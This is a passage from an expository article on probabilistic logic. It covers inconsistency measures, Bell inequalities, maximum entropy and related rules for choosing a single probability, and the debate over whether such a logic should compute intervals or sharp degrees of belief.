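- √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, if we use the ordinary straight-line distance
- 0.1 if we use the largest change

The interval for B runs from 0 to 0.7 with the total and from 0 to 0.6 with the other two distances. A drawback of using the largest change is that the disagreement about rain also makes us less certain about whether the train is late. With either of the other distances, the probability that the train is late stays at 0.2, because changing it would only add to the distance. But if only the largest change counts, and that is already 0.1, this probability can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 without increasing the distance.

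Potyka and Thimm measure the violation of a premise P(B|A) = d by the difference between P(A and B) and d × P(A), which keeps the calculation manageable. With this measure, a conflict about a rare condition adds little to the total violation. If rain has probability 0.01, and two forecasters put the probability of a flood given rain at 0.2 and 0.8, the total is only 0.006.

De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, connect such measures with betting losses. If the ticket on each sentence can pay at most $1, the largest loss that the customer can guarantee is $0.20. If the payouts on all the tickets can total at most $1, it is $0.10. These losses match the first and last measures in the list above.

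De Bona and Finger also show that three attractive requirements for a measure are incompatible:

- Consistency: the measure is 0 exactly when the premises are consistent.
- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities change the measure only slightly.
- Independence: removing a premise that belongs to no minimal conflict doesn't change the measure. A minimal conflict is an inconsistent set of premises that becomes consistent if we remove any one of them.

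We can see why by adding a premise that rain and a flood occur together with probability 0.3. In every model, P(A) + P(A→B) = 1 + P(A and B). If P(A) and P(A→B) are both 0.5, any two of the three premises are consistent, but all three together aren't, so the measure is above 0. If we then lower P(A) very slightly, the premises about A and A→B conflict by themselves, and this is the only minimal conflict. By independence, we can remove the new premise without changing the measure. The two remaining premises are almost consistent, so by continuity their measure is almost 0. The measure for all three premises has therefore dropped from a definite positive value to almost 0 after a tiny change in P(A), which breaks continuity.

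*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) attributes all three properties to a measure based on the smallest changes to the stated probabilities, but they can't all hold, and this measure fails independence. With the forecasters' original numbers, the new premise belongs to no minimal conflict, but adding it raises the smallest total change from 0.2 to 0.5. De Bona and Finger respond by weakening independence.

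The logician Jeff Paris and co-authors work with contradictory sentences that have no stated probabilities. They require every sentence's probability to meet a threshold, then ask how probable the conclusion must be. If the sentences are A, "not A" and C, the highest threshold that all three can meet is 0.5. C then has a probability of at least 0.5, but an unrelated sentence can have any probability, so the contradiction no longer entails everything.

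*An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2026) treats a statement about a probability as true to a degree. "The probability of A is 0.3" has degree 1 minus the distance between P(A) and 0.3. No distribution gives both forecasters' premises a degree above 0.9. One of the paper's two proposals weakens the premises according to how inconsistent they are. The other changes the logic, so that a conclusion follows only if its degree is never lower than that of the least true premise. The forecasters' premises then don't entail that an unrelated sentence has probability 0.9, since they can both have degree 0.9 while that claim has degree 0.1. Under this second proposal, modus ponens is no longer valid in general.

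### Bell inequalities

Physics provides a case in which measured frequencies violate Boole's conditions. A source sends out pairs of particles, one to Alice and one to Bob. Alice makes one of two measurements, a1 or a2, and Bob makes either b1 or b2. Every result is 0 or 1. Abramsky gives these probabilities, which quantum mechanics predicts for a suitable source and suitable measurements:

| Measurements | Sentence | Probability |
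|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | the results are equal | 1 |
| a1 and b2 | the results are equal | 0.75 |
| a2 and b1 | the results are equal | 0.75 |
| a2 and b2 | the results differ | 0.75 |

Suppose every pair of particles has a definite value for all four measurements, whether or not anyone makes them. The four sentences can't all be true of one pair. If a1 equals both b1 and b2, and a2 equals b1, then a2 also equals b2. At most three of the sentences are true in any world, so their probabilities can add up to at most 3. But the given probabilities add up to 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.25.

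The limit of 3 is a Bell inequality, named after the physicist John Bell. Pitowsky showed that Bell inequalities are conditions of possible experience in Boole's sense. *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* (2007) presents them this way, as the conditions under which probabilities lie in the convex hull of the worlds. They follow from logic and probability alone, although testing them takes an experiment.

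Pitowsky wrote that we live "on the edge of a logical contradiction" because quantum frequencies systematically violate Boole's conditions. It is logically impossible for frequencies counted in a single sample to violate these conditions. The quantum frequencies come from separate samples, but we would expect the conditions to hold for those too if the samples are large and random.

Abramsky replies that this overstates the challenge to logic. Nobody can make all four measurements on one pair of particles, so each row of the table comes from a different sample. Each row has an ordinary probability distribution, and the rows agree wherever they overlap. For example, a1 gives 0 half the time whichever measurement Bob makes. But no single distribution over all four results fits every row. Classical probability can describe this situation without contradiction.

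Betting illustrates the same point. By the sure-loss theorem, a bookmaker who sells tickets on the negations of the four sentences at these probabilities takes in $0.75 and owes at least $1. But each pair of particles can settle only one of the four tickets, so the customer can't be sure of collecting the $1.

*Is Quantum Mechanics Compatible with an Entirely Deterministic Universe?* argues that quantum mechanics doesn't violate the inequalities that Pitowsky derived from probability theory. One way to defend this is to treat each number in the table as a conditional probability, given that Alice and Bob make the two measurements in its row. These premises have a model, in which we choose one of the four rows at random and then draw the two results from that row's distribution.

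The violation means that at least one of three assumptions must be false: each pair of particles has fixed values for all four measurements, neither person's choice affects the other's result, and the choices don't favour pairs with particular values. If all three were true, the four samples would estimate probabilities from one model, and the sum of those estimates could exceed 3 only by chance. We can't tell from the inequality which assumption is false.

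In *Quantum Mechanics as a Theory of Probability*, Pitowsky (2005) later defended the view that the mathematics of quantum mechanics is a new theory of probability with its own algebra of events. On this view, Boole's conditions need not hold for events that nobody can observe together.

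## Which extra assumptions turn the range into a number?

To get a single number, we have to add an assumption to the premises. In the rain example, with P(A) = 0.7 and P(A→B) = 0.8, the premises don't determine how the 0.3 probability of a dry night divides between nights with a flood and nights without one. Someone who puts the probability of a flood at 0.65 has assumed that the street floods on half of all dry nights. Such an assumption can come from a general rule for choosing one model, from a judgement that some sentences are independent, or from an expert who supplies another probability.

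### Maximum entropy

The best-known rule chooses the model with the highest entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the worlds. For worlds with probabilities p1 to pn, the entropy is

H = −(p1 log p1 + … + pn log pn)

where a world with probability 0 adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2, four equally probable worlds have an entropy of 2, and a distribution that puts all the probability on one world has an entropy of 0. In the rain example, the model without any floods on dry nights has an entropy of 1.49. Splitting the 0.3 equally between the two dry worlds raises this to 1.79, the highest value that any model of the premises reaches.

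According to Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced the modern form of the rule in 1957 as a heuristic. Nilsson applied it to entailment, following a method of Peter Cheeseman's, reasoning that the resulting model adds the least information to the premises.

Consistent premises with exact probabilities or closed intervals always have exactly one model of maximum entropy. *Probabilistic Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCP* (Peñaloza and Potyka, 2016) derives this from two properties of entropy. Entropy is continuous, so it reaches a maximum on the closed and bounded set of models. It is also strictly concave, which means that an equal mixture of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the average of their entropies. Two different models therefore cannot both have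 maximum entropy, because their equal mixture would also be a model and would have a higher entropy.

Nilsson finds the model with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising a quantity under equations. At the maximum, the logarithm of each world's probability is a constant plus one number for each premise that is true in that world. Unless the premises force some world to have probability 0, each world's probability is therefore a product of a common factor k and one further factor for each true premise. If u is the factor for A and v the factor for A→B, the four worlds of the rain example have these probabilities:

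- p1 = kuv (rain and a flood)
- p2 = ku (rain and no flood)
- p3 = kv (a flood without rain)
- p4 = kv (neither)

Worlds 3 and 4 have the same probability because they agree on both premises. Together they have probability 1 − P(A), so each has half of that. We already know that p1 = P(A) + P(A→B) − 1, and adding p3 gives Nilsson's result:

P(B) = P(A→B) + P(A)/2 − 1/2

For the rain example, this is 0.8 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.65. The factors are k = 0.06, u = 10/3 and v = 2.5.

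Maximum entropy also gives Boole's answer to the challenge problem about rain, burst mains and floods. The premises of that problem left two quantities undetermined, and the product form supplies two more equations. One makes rain and a burst main independent on nights without a flood. The probability of a flood is then about 0.41, the same root that Boole chose from the range of 0.3 to 0.5.

### The projection method and the midpoint

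Nilsson's second method approximates the target's row of truth values when it isn't a linear combination of the premises' rows and the row of 1s. It uses the closest such combination, the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the target's row. For B, whose row is (1, 0, 1, 0), the closest combination is the row for A→B plus half of A's row minus half of the row of 1s, which gives (1, 0, ½, ½). Replacing each sentence's row with its probability, and the row of 1s with 1, gives 0.8 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.65 again.

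This is also the midpoint of the interval from 0.5 to 0.8. Nilsson remarks only that the projection "happens" to agree with the midpoint and with maximum entropy. The agreement doesn't hold in general, as these cases show:

| Premises | Target | Entailed interval | Maximum entropy | Projection | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) = 0.7, P(A→B) = 0.8 | B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
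| none | A or B | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6 | A and B | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| P(A) = 0.1, P(B) = 0.1 | A and B | 0 to 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

We can group the worlds that match on every premise. If the equations determine each group's total probability, the first two methods both divide that total equally among the group's worlds, so they give the same answer. That answer is also the midpoint of the range if the target is true in exactly half the worlds of every group where its truth value varies. In the first row of the table, the groups are world 1, world 2, and worlds 3 and 4 together, and the three equations determine their totals. In the last two rows, each of the four worlds is its own group, and three equations can't determine four totals.

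The projection gives −0.15, which isn't a probability. The method approximates the target's row without choosing a model, so its answer can fall outside the entailed interval.

### Independence and Bayesian networks

If A and B each have probability 0.5, the "and" bounds put the probability of "A and B" between 0 and 0.5. Assuming independence makes it 0.25. Maximum entropy also gives 0.25 without assuming independence, because its product form has a factor for A and a factor for B but none that links them.

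Independence can be hard to justify. Hosni and Landes note in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* that arguing for it becomes "very tricky" once we leave clear cases where the parts of a system can't interact. Assuming independence can also contradict the premises. In the rain example, A and A→B can't be independent, because the premises imply that the probability of rain and a flood together is 0.5, while independence would make it 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. We could consistently assume that A and B are independent, which makes the probability of a flood 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, but this would mean that rain makes no difference to the probability of flooding.

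A Bayesian network adds independence assumptions systematically. It is a graph in which each sentence has arrows coming from its parents, the sentences it directly depends on, and the arrows never form a loop. Each sentence has a table that lists its probability for each combination of its parents' truth values. Given its parents' truth values, a sentence is independent of all others except those reachable from it by following arrows. The probability of a world is then the product of one entry from each table, so every sentence has a single probability.

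Suppose we know the following:

- P(rain) = 0.5
- P(flood|rain) = 0.8 and P(flood|no rain) = 0.2
- P(road closed|flood) = 0.9 and P(road closed|no flood) = 0.1

The probability that the road is closed if it rains can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. Three sentences give eight worlds, and the five premises and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 give six equations, so two quantities remain free. At 0.9, the road closes on every rainy night with a flood, and it closes without a flood only on rainy nights.

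A network with arrows from rain to flood and from flood to closure adds the assumption that rain affects the road only by causing floods. This gives the two missing equations, one for nights with a flood and one for nights without. The answer is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Partial independence only narrows the range. Rain might also close the road by causing landslides on nights without a flood, so we might keep the independence equation only for nights with a flood. The answer then lies between 0.72 and 0.82. Incomplete probability tables also leave a range. If we keep the whole network but don't know P(flood|no rain), the probability that the road is closed can be anything from 0.42 to 0.82. Because independence isn't a linear condition, the possible values can have gaps when some of the tables are missing.

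Maximum entropy also gives 0.74 in this example, but it doesn't always agree with the network we would draw. Suppose rain and a burst main each have probability 0.5, and the street can flood only if both happen, in which case it floods with probability 0.5. In a network with arrows from both causes to the flood, the causes are independent, so they happen together with probability 0.25. Maximum entropy gives that combination probability 0.29, because it covers two worlds, one with a flood and one without, while every other combination of the causes covers only one.

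### The answer depends on how we divide the worlds

With no premises, maximum entropy gives every world the same probability. "Red" therefore has probability 1/2 if the worlds are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if they are "red", "blue" and "green". The entailed interval for "red" runs from 0 to 1 in both cases.

In a similar example from Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, an object is "colourful" with probability 1/2 if that is the only atomic sentence. If "colourful" instead means "red or blue or green", with each colour a separate atomic sentence, the probability is 7/8, because only one of the eight worlds makes all three false.

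In their second example, the premise is that half of all birds fly. If the atomic sentences are "it is a bird" and "it flies", the premise allows all four worlds to be equally probable, so the probability that it is a bird is 1/2. If we replace "it flies" with "it is a flying bird", only three worlds are consistent: it is a flying bird, it is a bird that doesn't fly, or it isn't a bird. The probability that it is a bird is then 2/3.

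The same thing happens in the rain example if we divide floods on dry nights into those from a burst main and those from other causes. There are then three dry worlds, each with probability 0.1, and the probability of a flood rises from 0.65 to 0.7, although we have learned nothing new about how often the street floods.

Dividing every world into the same number of parts doesn't change the answers. If we add the atomic sentence "the train is late", each world splits into two and a flood still has probability 0.65. Halpern and Koller explain the difference using relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q by adding up p log(p/q) over the worlds. The maximum-entropy model is the model closest to the uniform distribution in this sense. A new division therefore leaves all its answers unchanged exactly when the uniform distributions over the old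 and new worlds agree. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) makes the reference explicit by defining maximum entropy relative to a chosen measure over the worlds.

Every other rule that gives a single number has the problem to some extent. Suppose that a rule gives "colourful" some probability x between 0 and 1 when we have no premises, and that the choice of sentences makes no difference. The rule must also give x to "red", to "blue" and to "green", since we know nothing about those either. But if a colourful object has exactly one of these colours, its probability of being colourful is 3x, which isn't x. Halpern and Koller also prove that any rule that treats unrelated sentences as independent by default is affected by some changes in the choice of sentences.

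They propose a compromise that finds the closest model to each of many reference distributions. These can be, for example, all distributions in which the atomic sentences are independent, whatever their separate probabilities. If rain has probability 0.7 and strong wind has probability 0.6, this method gives 0.42 for both together, as maximum entropy does. But in the original rain example it allows every value strictly between 0.5 and 0.8 because, unlike maximum entropy, it doesn't assume that half of all dry nights have a flood.

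### Paris and Vencovská's axioms

Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská gave a different argument for maximum entropy in 1990. They listed common-sense requirements for a rule that takes any consistent set of linear premises and chooses one model, and they proved that only maximum entropy meets them all. Paris recalls in *What You See Is What You Get* (2014) that the result surprised them, and that critics accused them of inventing the requirements to reach it. Halpern and Koller describe three of these:

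- Renaming: if we only relabel the worlds, the probabilities move with the labels.
- Irrelevant information: premises about unrelated atomic sentences don't change the answer.
- Independence: if the premises give only P(C), P(A|C) and P(B|C), then A and B are independent given C.

Adamčík and Wilmers report in *The Irrelevant Information Principle for Collective Probabilistic Reasoning* that the second requirement is crucial to the proof and that almost no other common rule meets it. The centre of mass rule, which averages all the models with equal weight, fails to meet it. If the only premise is that P(A) is at least 0.5, the average value of P(A) is 0.75. Adding an unrelated atomic sentence, with no premise about it, increases the number of worlds from two to four and lowers the average to about 0.69. Maximum entropy gives 0.5 in both cases.

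John Shore and Rodney Johnson had published an axiomatic derivation in 1980, but they assumed that the rule maximises or minimises some function. Paris and Vencovská didn't need this assumption. Trésor and colleagues report Jos Uffink's finding that Shore and Johnson's axioms also fit a family of other rules. Paris later argued in *Common sense and maximum entropy* (1998) that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise maximum entropy.

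The axioms don't specify how to divide the worlds. Under the renaming requirement, the listed worlds are interchangeable unless the premises distinguish them. For example, if the only premise is that "A and B" has probability 1/3, the other three worlds must each have probability 2/9. Swapping the names of A and B would justify equal probabilities only for "A without B" and "B without A". To give "neither" the same probability, we have to accept that any exchange of worlds is just a relabelling.

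A stronger requirement, atomicity, is that the answer stays the same when a complex sentence such as "red or blue or green" replaces an atomic one. Paris proved that no rule that chooses a single model can meet it. In the derivation by Trésor and colleagues, the requirements other than invariance under relabelling lead to choosing the distribution with the smallest relative entropy from some reference distribution. Adding invariance makes that reference uniform.

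Paris defends the choice of worlds with an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. If the worlds are the six faces of a die, a one has probability 1/6. Seidenfeld instead divides the outcomes into 14 views, according to the top face and how its number compares with those on the visible side faces. A one on top is one of these 14 views, so it has probability 1/14. Paris replies that the 14-view description leaves out the symmetry of the die, which we know about, and that the axioms apply only if the premises contain everything relevant that we know. For someone who knew only that there were 14 alternatives, 1/14 would be reasonable.

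Others doubt that the axioms settle which rule to use. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) calls Shore and Johnson's theorem valuable but questions whether it should increase our confidence in maximum entropy. *Measure Selection* (2013) notes that the centre of mass breaks several of the usual rationality principles even though it comes from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. We can get it by treating all distributions over the worlds as equally probable, conditioning on the premises, and averaging what remains. Since few people would call those steps irrational, the paper concludes that the principles can't be the only standard of rationality.

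If the premise is that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.5 and 1, maximum entropy gives 0.5 and the centre of mass gives 0.75. Paris argues for 0.5 because someone with no information would already have given heads this probability, and the premise follows from that belief. However, 0.75 may be better if we are estimating the coin's long-run frequency and want a small squared error.

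### Asking an expert for the missing numbers

Another way to get a single answer is to ask for the missing probabilities. *Compressed Constraints in Probabilistic Logic and Their Revision* (Snow 2013, written around 1991) describes a 1989 proposal by T. Kane to ask for the target's conditional probability where the premises allow it to be either true or false. In the rain example, we would merge the two dry worlds and ask how often the street floods on a dry night. If the answer is 5%, the probability of a flood is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.515. Maximum entropy in effect sets this conditional probability to 50%, which few people who know the street would accept.

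Kane's method needs more work from the expert, and the number of questions can grow quickly. Snow reduces this number by merging worlds that differ in only one truth value and marking that value "don't care". For a rule such as "if A1, A2 and A3, then B", merging leaves five worlds instead of 16. To revise probabilities after new evidence, Snow first chooses one representative distribution, such as the one with maximum entropy or one that puts the target in the middle of its interval.

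The midpoint works for a single conclusion, but the midpoints for several conclusions can be inconsistent with each other. With no premises about A and B, each of the four worlds has an interval from 0 to 1, so each midpoint is 1/2 and the four add up to 2 instead of 1. Maximum entropy and the centre of mass avoid this because each gives a single model that determines every probability.

In *Nilsson's Probabilistic Entailment Extended to Dempster-Shafer Theory*, McLeish (1987) argued that Nilsson's scheme with maximum entropy doesn't always give acceptable results, and replaced probabilities with belief functions. A belief function can assign weight to a set of worlds without dividing it among them. In the rain example, we could leave the 0.3 on "it's a dry night" without deciding how much of it goes to worlds with floods.

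### Maximum entropy inside newer logics

Some newer systems use maximum entropy for only part of the problem. Peñaloza and Potyka's logic ALCP separates general rules from the contexts in which they hold. It uses maximum entropy to choose probabilities for the contexts. It still computes an interval for each conclusion, because the rules may leave a conclusion undecided in some contexts.

In a medical example, antibiotic resistance has probability 0.05 overall and 0.8 given heavy use of antibiotics. One rule states that antibiotics can successfully treat bacterial infections when there is neither resistance nor heavy use. The two premises put the probability of this context between 0.9375 and 0.95, and maximum entropy gives about 0.941. The conclusion that antibiotics can successfully treat bacterial infections therefore has a probability of at least about 0.941. It still has a range because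 it could also hold in other contexts. Choosing a single distribution matters little here because the premises already confine the context's probability to a narrow interval.

Adamčík and Wilmers study the social entropy process, a related method for experts who disagree. It first finds the distributions with the smallest total relative entropy from the experts' models, then chooses the one with the highest entropy. In their example, one expert puts a valve's chance of failing at 4% and another puts it at 8%. The process gives about 5.7%, slightly below the average of 6%.

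## Is the interval what a probabilistic logic should compute?

Maximum entropy and similar rules choose a single probability from the entailed interval by adding an assumption to the premises. Whether a probabilistic logic should do this depends on whether it only has to work out what the premises guarantee or also has to supply a degree of belief that someone can act on.

### The case for the interval

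In the rain example, with P(A) = 0.7 and P(A→B) = 0.8, the entailed interval for the probability of a flood is 0.5 to 0.8. A narrower range of 0.55 to 0.75 would exclude the model in which the street never floods on a dry night, although the premises allow it. A wider range of 0.4 to 0.9 would be correct but would omit that the premises guarantee a probability of at least 0.5. Only the entailed interval avoids both faults. Haenni and colleagues point out that finding the smallest correct range also gives all the others, which are the ranges that contain it.

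Adding premises can only narrow the interval, so we never have to withdraw an interval we have already derived. Several people can therefore add premises to a shared collection without invalidating conclusions already drawn from it. Changing an existing premise can still invalidate those conclusions. If we lower P(A) from 0.7 to 0.4, the probability of a flood can be as low as 0.2.

We can also use the resulting intervals as premises for further conclusions. Frisch and Haddawy note that exact probabilities don't allow this, since exact premises can yield a range. A logic limited to exact probabilities could not express many of its own conclusions. Suppose we add that "if the street floods, the road closes" has probability 0.9, again as a material conditional. This and the interval for a flood imply that the probability of a closed road is between 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4 and 0.9. The linear program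 for all three premises gives the same interval.

Another advantage of intervals is that they distinguish a well-supported probability of 0.5 from ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that we know to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. If we had to give a single probability of heads, it would probably be 0.5 for both coins. With intervals, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the other.

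Defenders of single probabilities reply that we would respond differently to new evidence about the two coins. If we initially treat every bias of the unknown coin as equally probable, one toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. For the fair coin, it stays at 1/2. But according to the encyclopedia, this difference can't justify preferring to bet on the fair coin now, when heads has probability 1/2 for both.

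However, the width of an interval doesn't measure how much evidence we have. Suppose we know nothing about a sentence X, and a fair coin is tossed independently of X. Then "the coin lands heads if and only if X is true" has a probability of exactly 0.5, because heads and tails are equally probable whether or not X is true. We get an exact value without any evidence about X. Conversely, two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can give us a lot of evidence and still leave a wide interval.

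### A bet on the flood

One complaint is that intervals are often too wide to guide action. Suppose a ticket costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the street floods. The expected gain from buying it is P(B) − 0.60, which ranges from −$0.10 to $0.20 across the models, while the gain from declining is zero.

There are several decision rules for sets of probabilities. One of them, the worst-case rule, chooses the option whose lowest expected gain is highest.

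Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a version of the worst-case rule, as did Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Under this rule we should decline the ticket, because −$0.10 is less than 0. Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that has the highest expected gain in at least one model, sometimes with further conditions that depend on the person's values. Buying is best if P(B) is 0.8 and declining is best if it is 0.5, so without such conditions the rule permits both.

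| Price | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain | Worst-case rule | Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.45 | $0.05 | $0.35 | buy | buy |
| $0.60 | −$0.10 | $0.20 | decline | either |
| $0.85 | −$0.35 | −$0.05 | decline | decline |

The interval therefore leaves the choice open only for prices between $0.50 and $0.80. Many practical decisions are the same for every probability in the interval. For example, a flood barrier that costs $1,000 and prevents $5,000 of damage is worth putting up if the probability of a flood is above 0.2, and the whole interval is above 0.2. A narrower interval, from 0.15 to 0.25, wouldn't settle whether to put up the barrier, because it includes probabilities on both sides of 0.2.

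Maximum entropy gives a flood probability 0.65, so under that rule you would buy the $0.60 ticket, with an expected gain of $0.05. But that estimate assumes that the street floods on half of all dry nights. If it never floods without rain, buyers lose an average of $0.10 per ticket. The interval shows that it would help to know the probability that the night is dry and the street floods. If that probability is at most 0.05, P(B) is at most 0.55, and you would decline the ticket under both rules.

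One objection to Levi's rule is that it gives no guidance when it permits both options. Jon Williamson argues that this kind of incomparability leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that representing incomparable options was one of the reasons for using sets of probabilities. Incomparability also differs from indifference. If we were indifferent between buying and declining at $0.60, a one-cent discount would make buying the better option. Levi's rule still permits both options at $0.59.

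### Must rational belief be a single number?

Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce all hold that weak or unspecific evidence calls for imprecise belief. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence doesn't single out a probability that the next object is toothpaste, so more computing power wouldn't help. Levi called precise judgements in such cases "unwarranted and arbitrary".

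Elga nevertheless argues that perfectly rational people have sharp probabilities. We can adapt the argument to the flood ticket. Someone offers to sell us a ticket for $0.60, then immediately offers to buy one for $0.70. We know about both offers in advance, and our beliefs about the flood don't change in between. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $0.10.

Anyone with a single probability for a flood will accept at least one offer, since buying looks good if that probability is above 0.6 and selling looks good if it is below 0.7. With the interval from 0.5 to 0.8, each offer has an expected gain between −$0.10 and $0.20. Levi's rule therefore permits us to refuse both, even though accepting both is certain to be better. Elga considers refusing both irrational. Levi accepted the consequence, arguing that we need not use the same distribution for both choices.

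Elga also considers rules that would forbid refusing both offers:

- **Use the midpoint.** If a sentence has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, a $100 ticket on it is worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence can't justify a belief of exactly 0.45, it can't justify this exact price either.
- **Narrow the range after each choice.** Refusing the first offer would eliminate the models that favoured accepting it. But then choosing a rain poncho over a suede jacket would make someone more confident of rain, without any new evidence about the weather.
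- **Judge whole plans or sequences of choices.** Suppose Sally cares only about money. Accepting or refusing the second offer has the same effect on her money whether she refused the first or never received it. Elga concludes that her earlier refusal can't change what rationality requires.

The argument doesn't work against the worst-case rule if we consider the second offer when deciding on the first. If we bought the ticket for $0.60, we would then sell it for $0.70, because selling guarantees a gain of $0.10, while the expected gain from keeping it could be as low as −$0.10. If we refused the first offer, we would also refuse the second and gain nothing. The rule therefore tells us to accept both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes this point but notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

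A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how new information can turn a precise probability into the widest possible interval. Let X be a sentence we know nothing about. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and doesn't let us see which is which. Before the toss, heads has probability 0.5. The coin lands with "X" showing. Now we know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads equals P(X), which can be anything from 0 to 1. If "not X" had shown, the probability of heads would have been 1 − P(X), which has the same range.

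This widening is called dilation. Suppose that before looking at the coin, we can buy a ticket for $0.45 that pays $1 on heads. Its expected gain is $0.05. After we look, the lowest expected gain is −$0.45 whichever side shows, so under the worst-case rule we would decline. If we expect to follow the rule, we should pay up to $0.05 to avoid looking.

White argues that if we know our range will be 0 to 1 whatever we see, it should be 0 to 1 already. But in each model, the current probability of 0.5 is the average of the two later probabilities. For example, if P(X) is 0.9, heads will have probability 0.9 if "X" shows and 0.1 if "not X" shows. The two later intervals are the same, but they come from different sets of distributions. This answers the charge of inconsistency, although under the worst-case rule we should still avoid free information.

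Another objection concerns accuracy. If forecasts are penalised by their squared error, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 expects the smallest penalty from reporting exactly 0.7. This makes squared error a "strictly proper" scoring rule. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. They conclude that Joyce can't hold both that beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth and that rational beliefs can be imprecise.

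### What follows and what to believe

These objections concern what people should believe or do, and a logic need not settle either question. "A or B" entails neither A nor B, but we don't usually count this as a defect of classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Adams and Levine among the defenders of the view that probability logic is deductive. On this view, the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 is what follows from the premises, and it is correct even if Elga is right about belief. Someone with sharp probabilities of 0.7 for rain and 0.8 for the conditional still needs a probability for the flood in this interval.

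Others want the logic to yield a degree of belief. Haenni and colleagues describe objective Bayesianism, which requires beliefs to fit the evidence and otherwise be spread as evenly as possible. With finitely many worlds, this means maximizing entropy. One argument for this view is that extreme beliefs tend to trigger risky actions. But evenly spread beliefs don't always lead to the safer choice. Someone who maximizes entropy would take the $0.60 flood ticket, while someone who follows the worst-case rule would decline it.

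With maximum entropy, a new premise can also overturn an earlier conclusion. From the two rain premises, we conclude that the probability of a flood is 0.65, and therefore that it is above 0.6. If we add the premise that a flood without rain has probability 0.05, the probability of a flood drops to 0.55, so both conclusions are false. The entailed interval did not support either conclusion, even before we added the premise.

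Haenni and colleagues show that maximum entropy keeps a weaker guarantee: adding a premise that its distribution already satisfies changes nothing. For example, it already gives a flood without rain a probability of 0.15, so adding this as a premise leaves the answer at 0.65. Overturning conclusions is reasonable for a theory of belief, since beliefs should respond to evidence, but it means we have to recheck every earlier conclusion when we add a premise.

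Neither approach allows learning from experience without further assumptions. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the probability that it is the 90% coin can be anything from 0 to 1. Three heads in a row multiply the odds in favour of the 90% coin by 729, but the range is still 0 to 1, because the prior probability can be as close to 0 as we like. Walley accepts this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance. A slightly narrower prior range makes learning possible. If it runs from 0.01 to 0.99, three heads raise the lower end to 0.88.

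Maximum entropy faces a similar problem. With no premises about ravens, it assigns probability 1/2 to the 101st raven being black, even conditional on the first 100 being black. Haenni and colleagues reply that after we observe the ravens, the frequency of black ones becomes a new constraint, which puts the probability that the next raven is black near 1. But adding the same constraint as a premise would also narrow the entailed interval.

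### Separate intervals lose links between sentences

The strongest technical objection is that a list of intervals can leave out much of what the premises imply. Suppose the only premise is that exactly one of A and B is true. P(A) and P(B) can each be anything from 0 to 1, but they must add up to 1. The two intervals alone would allow both probabilities to be 0.9.

Separate intervals can leave out information that matters for bets. If exactly one of A and B is true, a ticket that pays $1 on A and another that pays $1 on B are together worth exactly $1, so buying both for $0.90 guarantees a gain of $0.10. If we knew only that the probabilities of A and B each lie in [0, 1], the expected gain could be anything from −$0.90 to $1.10.

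Haenni and colleagues give a case in which computing a separate interval for each probability fails to preserve one of the premises. Suppose P(A and B) = 0.3 and B is never true without A. Then P(A) and P(B|A) can each be anything from 0.3 to 1. Their product must be 0.3, but if we choose them independently from their intervals, it can be anything from 0.09 to 1. We can preserve the premise by also recording that P(B|A) = 0.3/x when P(A) = x.

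Lost links can also change a decision. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution makes both choices maximise expected gain, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.

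The worst-case rule yields both preferences. It ranks red above blue because red has probability 1/3 and blue's probability can be 0. It ranks "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow" because the first has probability 2/3 and the second's can be as low as 1/3. But if we knew only that blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, the lowest probability of "blue or yellow" would be 0, and the rule would reverse the second preference.

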